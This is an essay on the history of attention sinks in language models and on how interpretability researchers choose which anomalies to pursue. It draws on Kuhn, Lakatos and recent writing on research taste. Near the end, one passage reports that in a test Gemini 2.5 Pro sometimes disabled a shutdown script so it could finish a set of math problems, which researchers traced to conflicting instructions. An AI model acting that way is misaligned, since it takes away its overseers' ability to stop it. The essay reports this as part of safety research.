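In Kuhn's sense, an anomaly violates an expectation, and it isn't obvious that the stripe violated one, since nobody had a theory of where BERT's attention should go. Outlier dimensions did, because Anthropic's 2021 framework implied that no coordinate of the residual stream should be special. The summary of the 2023 study of outliers on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, opens with that conflict between theory and observation. The group investigated the anomaly that contradicted its theory and did not pursue the resting position, which was consistent with it. Kuhn would have expected this, though it is only one pair of choices.

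Kuhn's account of normal research may not apply to interpretability. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), argue that the field has no established paradigm and that even its most basic abstractions are open to debate. They recommend Kuhn's book especially for its discussion of early research on electricity, in which competing schools focused on different phenomena. The history of sinks resembles that early research more than it resembles normal research, since language analysts, circuit researchers and quantization engineers each had their own name for part of the pattern and their own reason to notice it.

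They also recommend *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, a dialogue about how mathematicians treat awkward cases. A class discusses Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of corners $V$, edges $E$ and faces $F$:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

Euler's formula says that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. A cube fits, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. One could declare that the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring, or limit the theorem to a safe class, such as convex solids. Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that fails. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube, so the theorem needs a condition that rules such solids out.

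Filtering attention is closest to limiting the theorem. Vig and Belinkov reported the first token's share of attention and then made claims about the rest. In place of a theorem, people who read attention maps shared an assumption, that a head takes most from the tokens it attends to most. The stripe is a counterexample, and filtering hides it without correcting the assumption. Kobayashi and colleagues did what Lakatos recommended. They found the faulty step, which was ignoring the length of the vector being copied, and changed the measure to include it.

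### What practical pressure supplies

When rounding BERT's numbers to 8 bits lowered its score by 12 points, the engineers at Qualcomm knew that something was wrong. They could find the source by restoring one part of the model at a time, and they could tell when they had fixed it. Engineers also had a reason to change models, whether by rounding their numbers or shortening their memory, so they ran experiments on sinks before they knew that sinks existed. Someone studying grammar had no such reason to remove SEP.

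But a score doesn't show whether researchers have explained an anomaly or only worked around it. Anyone who only wanted an accurate 8-bit model could stop at LLM.int8() or SmoothQuant. If those workarounds had added no overhead and worked in every case, Bondarenko and colleagues would have had less reason to look further.

Whether a practical failure leads researchers to notice an anomaly also depends on which model they test. With a plain sliding window, Llama-2's predictions collapsed, while Falcon-7B's got worse without collapsing. An engineer who tried only Falcon-7B could easily have blamed the shorter memory and investigated no further.

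### Three views of research taste

Researchers often call the ability to choose good problems "research taste". Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that it is hard to learn because testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback each year. His exercises include ways to get feedback with less work, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas or watching what happens when someone else tries one. Another exercise is to read the history of science and ask why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.

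In his note, Olah also repeats a remark by the scientist Michael Nielsen that people avoid messy fields, even though the mess may hide simple ideas that nobody has found yet. The remark would not have helped much with sinks, because by the end of 2020 the no-op explanation had made the stripe look tidy.

In their 2024 essay, Olah and Jermyn caution against relying on summary statistics in a young field, because a single number hides most of the data and researchers don't yet know which numbers to trust. In one of their own projects, such statistics looked promising until someone inspected the features by hand. They prefer to start with what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise or a measurement artifact. Their standard example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells seen under a microscope.

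To apply this to the stripe, one has to rule out duller sources. In GPT-2, the causal mask gives the first token an advantage even if heads have no preferences. If every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the first token's average share in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

For 28 tokens, about the average length in Vig and Belinkov's data, this is 14%. They measured 57%, so the mask alone can't produce the stripe. Olah and Jermyn would therefore probably have told a researcher in 2020 to treat the stripe as real and look at it before filtering it out. Their advice is less useful for deciding whether a real pattern deserves a year of work. They think interpretability is full of striking patterns that nobody has studied, which makes the choice harder.

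In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a more practical approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and instead chose problems that seemed likely to help make advanced AI safe. They measure progress with a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the larger goal. They accept curiosity as a way to find ideas but warn that it can lead to unproductive detours, so they suggest exploring for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then running a test. The test can be as simple as checking whether an intervention has the predicted effect. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first.

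This advice would have been good for sinks in 2020, at least for the first two weeks. The no-op explanation predicts that a model should get worse if its heads can't attend to the first token. Testing this takes one change to the attention mask and a text to measure loss on. A researcher who ran the test in 2020 might have found what two teams found by accident in 2023.

It is less clear whether the project would have continued. Nanda and colleagues want the work to connect to something important, and in 2020 few people needed a model to generate text indefinitely. They also hold work on very small models, such as GPT-2 small, to a higher standard because the results may not hold in larger ones. That worry is reasonable, though this pattern did appear in larger models.

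A critic similarly argues in *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) that judging understanding by a metric selects for work that passes the test rather than work that produces understanding. The 2019 no-op result improved no score, so it might have failed such a test. But Nanda and colleagues also count a prediction about an intervention as a test, and testing Clark and colleagues' idea that way would have taken it further than their gradients did. Nanda and colleagues also concede that undirected work may produce the biggest discoveries, and argue only that too many researchers already prefer it.

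In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team set itself a time horizon too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully, but now gives more weight to work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Another is that companies need to investigate why models have misbehaved.

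A project begun at the end of 2020 would have reached 18 months in mid-2022. *Quantizable Transformers* appeared in June 2023 and StreamingLLM that September, so on the actual timeline sinks would have failed the test. But those dates reflect when people took up the problem rather than how long it takes to solve. The Qualcomm team had published the 8-bit failure and its suspicion about SEP by September 2021. Someone who already knew the no-op literature might have finished the argument within the 18 months, but would have had to guess in 2020 that it would matter for quantization.

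The horizon still leaves some room for basic research. Lindsey keeps the basic science of model cognition and generalization among the team's directions, and a study of sinks could have qualified. Nanda and colleagues describe Lindsey's approach as fairly exploratory. The team picks an interesting question or an odd behavior, tries many things until it understands what is happening, and uses an objective task mainly to check the result at the end.

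All of these researchers encountered attention sinks at some point. Olah and Nanda co-wrote the 2021 framework that described the first token as a resting position. Jermyn and Lindsey co-wrote the report that lists six questions about attention, none of them about sinks. They had good reasons to study other things, and induction heads were arguably a better topic in 2021. Still, their choices suggest that a researcher's current question influences what they study more than their general views about research taste do.

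### Anomalies that people found by looking

Researchers sometimes explain anomalies that cause no practical problems, such as glitch tokens. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the tokens in GPT models' vocabulary by the similarity of their vectors when they noticed odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", close to the center of the whole set. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat these strings, the models produced unrelated words, evasions or insults.

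Within weeks, people had a plausible explanation. Several of the strings were Reddit usernames that were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the models, so the models had barely learned how to process them. The few tokens that Sun and colleagues couldn't turn into sinks by placing them first were mostly of this sort too.

People investigated glitch tokens even though no product had failed. Anyone with access to the models could type one in and see a bizarre answer, so many people tried. A stripe in an attention map, by contrast, has no visible effect on the model's answers until someone removes the token. Both glitch tokens and the sinks of 2023 could be studied with a quick experiment that gave a dramatic result, and practical pressure is only one way to come across such an experiment.

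A study of the BOS token posted on an online forum in 2025 also began in curiosity. Its author, who claimed no expertise in language models, wanted to know why one token behaves so differently from the rest. In GPT-2 small, the author increased coordinate 447 of the first token slightly, just after normalization. From layer 4 on, attention to the first token rose in 99.9% of all combinations of a head and a position. The author then traced the coordinate's growth to an early MLP layer. (Ran-Milo and colleagues seem to have had this post in mind when they credited earlier work on one of GPT-2's sink coordinates.)

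The author found it odd that the same MLP weights have to process ordinary words and build the sink. To separate these functions, they trained a model with an extra learned vector in each block that replaced the first token's residual stream after the MLP. Values at the first token then stayed between −3 and 3, compared with about 3,000 in the original GPT-2, and heads still attended to it heavily. The comparison with a standard model was inconclusive because the standard training runs broke down after about 8 billion tokens, possibly because of a programming error.

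Later, the author reported that a simple application of these ideas had set a record of 171 seconds on eight H100 GPUs in a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. The author didn't isolate how much of the gain came from the treatment of the first token. In this case, curiosity soon led to a practical result. The case is less useful as a guide to picking an anomaly, because sinks were already famous by 2025 and the author could build on several years of papers.

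Studying an anomaly for years doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. InceptionV1, an early image model, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers made it a standard example of how networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron, an idea that shaped much of the field. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped to propose the idea, argued that they had misread the evidence. In an account quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes opening a grid of images seen hundreds of times before, spending a few seconds for once on what they might have in common, and finding what seemed to be a V shape.

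According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and doesn't consider the work a major update. If Cammarata is right about this neuron, researchers neglected an anomaly that had been correctly explained in passing and built on another that had been explained incorrectly.

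### The anomalies nobody remembers

All of these cases are flawed evidence because people remember attention sinks only because they turned out to matter. Nobody writes the history of an odd pattern that a researcher filtered out and that never caused trouble, so this history can't show how often filtering is a mistake. Olah raised the same problem in response to a researcher who recalled that the best projects were those everyone had called useless. Many projects that really were useless were probably called useless too.

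Olah and Jermyn answer part of this. They argue that Hooke's cells were real even if he looked at hundreds of dull things and didn't report them, because the pattern was too detailed to have arisen by chance. The same is true of the stripe. This argument supports the claim that the anomaly exists, but not the advice to look for more, which depends on how many dull things researchers have to examine for each interesting one.

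Some anomalies turn out to have ordinary explanations, and researchers occasionally publish them. Nanda and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. This looked alarming, but when they read the model's written reasoning, they found that the model was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The result was useful, but it didn't open a line of research comparable to the one on attention sinks.

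An example with invented numbers shows why the rate matters. Suppose researchers have picked out 1,000 anomalies, of which 10 are important. Fully investigating whether an anomaly is important takes ten working days, but a half-day test flags 9 of the 10 important ones and 10% of the other 990.

| Approach | Days of work | Important anomalies found |
|---|---|---|
| Study all 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
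| Test all 1,000, then study the 108 flagged | 1,580 | 9 |
| Test all 1,000, if the test flags 50% of the unimportant ones | 5,540 | 9 |

A researcher who had to investigate the anomalies would want a quick test to filter them first and would care a great deal about false alarms, although someone who knew only the 10 important cases would conclude that filtering is always a mistake. Nobody knows the real numbers, but false alarms could easily be common, because a trained model may depend on many arbitrary details, and removing almost any of them can do some damage.

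### Checks a researcher could apply

The history of sinks suggests a few tests that would be easy enough to run routinely. The simplest is to record what an analysis excludes and how much. Vig and Belinkov did this, so their readers can see that they set aside more than half of the model's attention. For activation patching, the equivalent is to list what the two prompts have in common, because the method cancels it out.

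A researcher can then delete the excluded part and, in a separate test, replace it with its average, to see whether either change damages the model's performance. Deleting Llama-2's massive activations did damage, but replacing them with their average did not, so the model needed a constant there rather than information about the text. If both changes had done damage, the activations would probably have carried information. If neither had, the researcher would have had a better reason to exclude them from the analysis, though another part of the model might have compensated.

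Searching for the same pattern under other names is also worthwhile. The early studies of sinks used unrelated terms, but they shared details that someone could have matched, such as the tokens involved or the coordinates of BERT's outliers. When a workaround succeeds, its developers could write down what they still can't explain, so that others don't assume the problem is solved.

These checks come from a single case, the history of sinks, so success on that case would be only weak evidence that they work. They might have failed even there. If Clark and colleagues had blocked attention to SEP in BERT, the heads might have switched to CLS or full stops with little loss of performance, and the researchers might have concluded that SEP didn't matter. In the models Xiao and colleagues tested, the damage from losing the first token ranged from mild to catastrophic, so the result would also have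 depended on which model was tested.

A fairer test would start from anomalies whose importance nobody knows yet. Researchers could list everything left out of the analyses in a few dozen recent interpretability papers, delete each item in several models, and follow up those whose deletion damages performance. The proportion that led to something new would be a first estimate of how often such follow-up succeeds, which the history of sinks can't provide.
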